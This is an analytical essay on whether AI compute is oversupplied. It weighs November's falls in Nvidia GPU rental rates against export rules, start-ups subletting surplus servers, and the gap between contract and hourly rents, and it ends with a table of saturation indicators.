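The fall in AI chip rents in November is a good test case because it had at least three possible causes. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", with sellers of Nvidia servers offering discounts and faster delivery. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relayed the story, reported that an executive at a company that runs AI models for others said rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

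Cheah and the executive both rent chips, so they benefit from talk of falling rents, and buyers who can get chips with a phone call don't need to attend trading events. The gap between rents on long and short contracts is more informative. Ornn's on-demand rent for the B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Suppose renters had expected a chip's hourly rent to be $7, $6, $5, $4 and $3 over the next five years, so that a five-year contract cost the average, $5. If the contract rent then falls 35% to $3.25 while the first year's rent slips only to $6.50, renters must expect the last four years to average about $2.44 instead of $4.50. When rents on long contracts fall much faster than hourly rents, renters with money at stake are therefore forecasting that chips will be plentiful. SemiAnalysis has tracked rents for contracts from one month to five years since 2023, so its clients can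 check whether the gap lasts.

New American export rules may explain part of the fall in rents. On 16 November the Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, and operators in Southeast Asia began offering those chips to other customers. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the affected Chinese work used 0.5 to 0.75 GW of IT capacity. With cooling and losses, that is less than 2% of the world's AI capacity. This would barely affect rents if every chip were for hire, but most are used by their owners or rented out on multi-year contracts. If a tenth of the world's chips trade on the open market, the freed chips could increase that supply by as much as 17%, and at an elasticity of 1.1 rents would fall by about 14%. SemiAnalysis measured a 10% fall in contract rents for the B300 and GB300. In China, where the same rule made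 chips scarcer, the price of a B300 server had risen by nearly half in a few months.

Rents for other chips support that explanation. In the week to 28 November the B300's rent fell 5.7% while rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Falling demand would probably have lowered them all. But the rule can't explain everything. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups had rented more than they needed. One of them, a well-known company with tens of millions of dollars of monthly revenue, was already reselling the surplus, according to 聯合新聞網. But a different broker had always expected developers to let out their clusters between training runs, which would be routine.

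SpaceX was both renting out chips and trying to rent them. It had cut its prices for small clusters, and Google and Anthropic can leave their contracts with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Yet in early December Elon Musk wrote that the company "desperately" wanted to rent chips to run Grok, so that it could keep the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that he wanted only GB300s that were already running, with good software and security. He named no price, so this doesn't prove a shortage, but it suggests that chips available today were worth more to him than chips promised for next year, which fits the gap between hourly and long-term rents.

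The figures for the share of chips in use are the weakest of all. Ornn's 90% for the A100 includes rented chips that sit idle. Galaxy reported that the use of H100s on Ornn's books rose after new open models came out, but gave no number. Epoch AI's 71% is the average share of its rated power that the equipment draws, which can fall because of inefficient software as well as a lack of work. Chip rent indices also come mostly from neoclouds, and the largest clouds, which dominate the demand for chips, don't publish how much of their capacity is in use. The best substitute for those companies is whether sales speed up when new buildings open, as Azure's did in the September quarter.

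No single measure in the table below would be enough to show saturation. Saturation would become likely if rents for the newest chips, including those in large clusters, stayed below full cost for two or three quarters and neither a new rule nor a better chip explained the fall. If the share of chips rented out then fell too, there would be a glut. OpenAI's revenue is already below the level that Van Nieuwerburgh's method requires of an AI company, but a fast-growing company can fall short for a few years without having built too much.

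| Indicator | Reading that would show saturation | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent for the newest chips | B300 below about $2.70 for large builders, or $4.00–5.80 for small ones | $7.19 in late November, down 7% since October |
| Contract rents for the newest chips | Falling for two or three quarters, for large clusters too | Down 10% in November; Musk says large clusters are getting dearer |
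| Multi-year rents against hourly rents | Long contracts fall much faster for several months | Multi-year down 20–40% by some accounts; hourly B200 down 8.8% over 8–24 November |
| Rent for old chips | H100 below its six-year depreciation path | $3.19 in November, nearly 30% above January |
| Share of chips on hire | Still high, with developers subletting widely; a fall would point to a glut | 90% of Ornn's A100s in September, up from 74% in March; some start-ups subletting |
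| Revenue per GW a year | Below $9.4bn for a landlord or $18.9bn for an AI company | Microsoft about $14bn from OpenAI; Anthropic about $21bn and OpenAI about $13bn in spring |
| Contract terms | New tenants refuse to sign for more than a year or to pay in advance | Featherless signed for three to five years in November; SpaceX's tenants can leave at 90 days' notice |
| Age at retirement | Owners remove working chips under five years old and leave the racks empty | Some V100s still in use after nearly ten years |
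| Work on the last machines | Token use grows for a year while spending stays flat or falls | Tokens up about 29% and spending up 1.65% in October, among Ramp's businesses |
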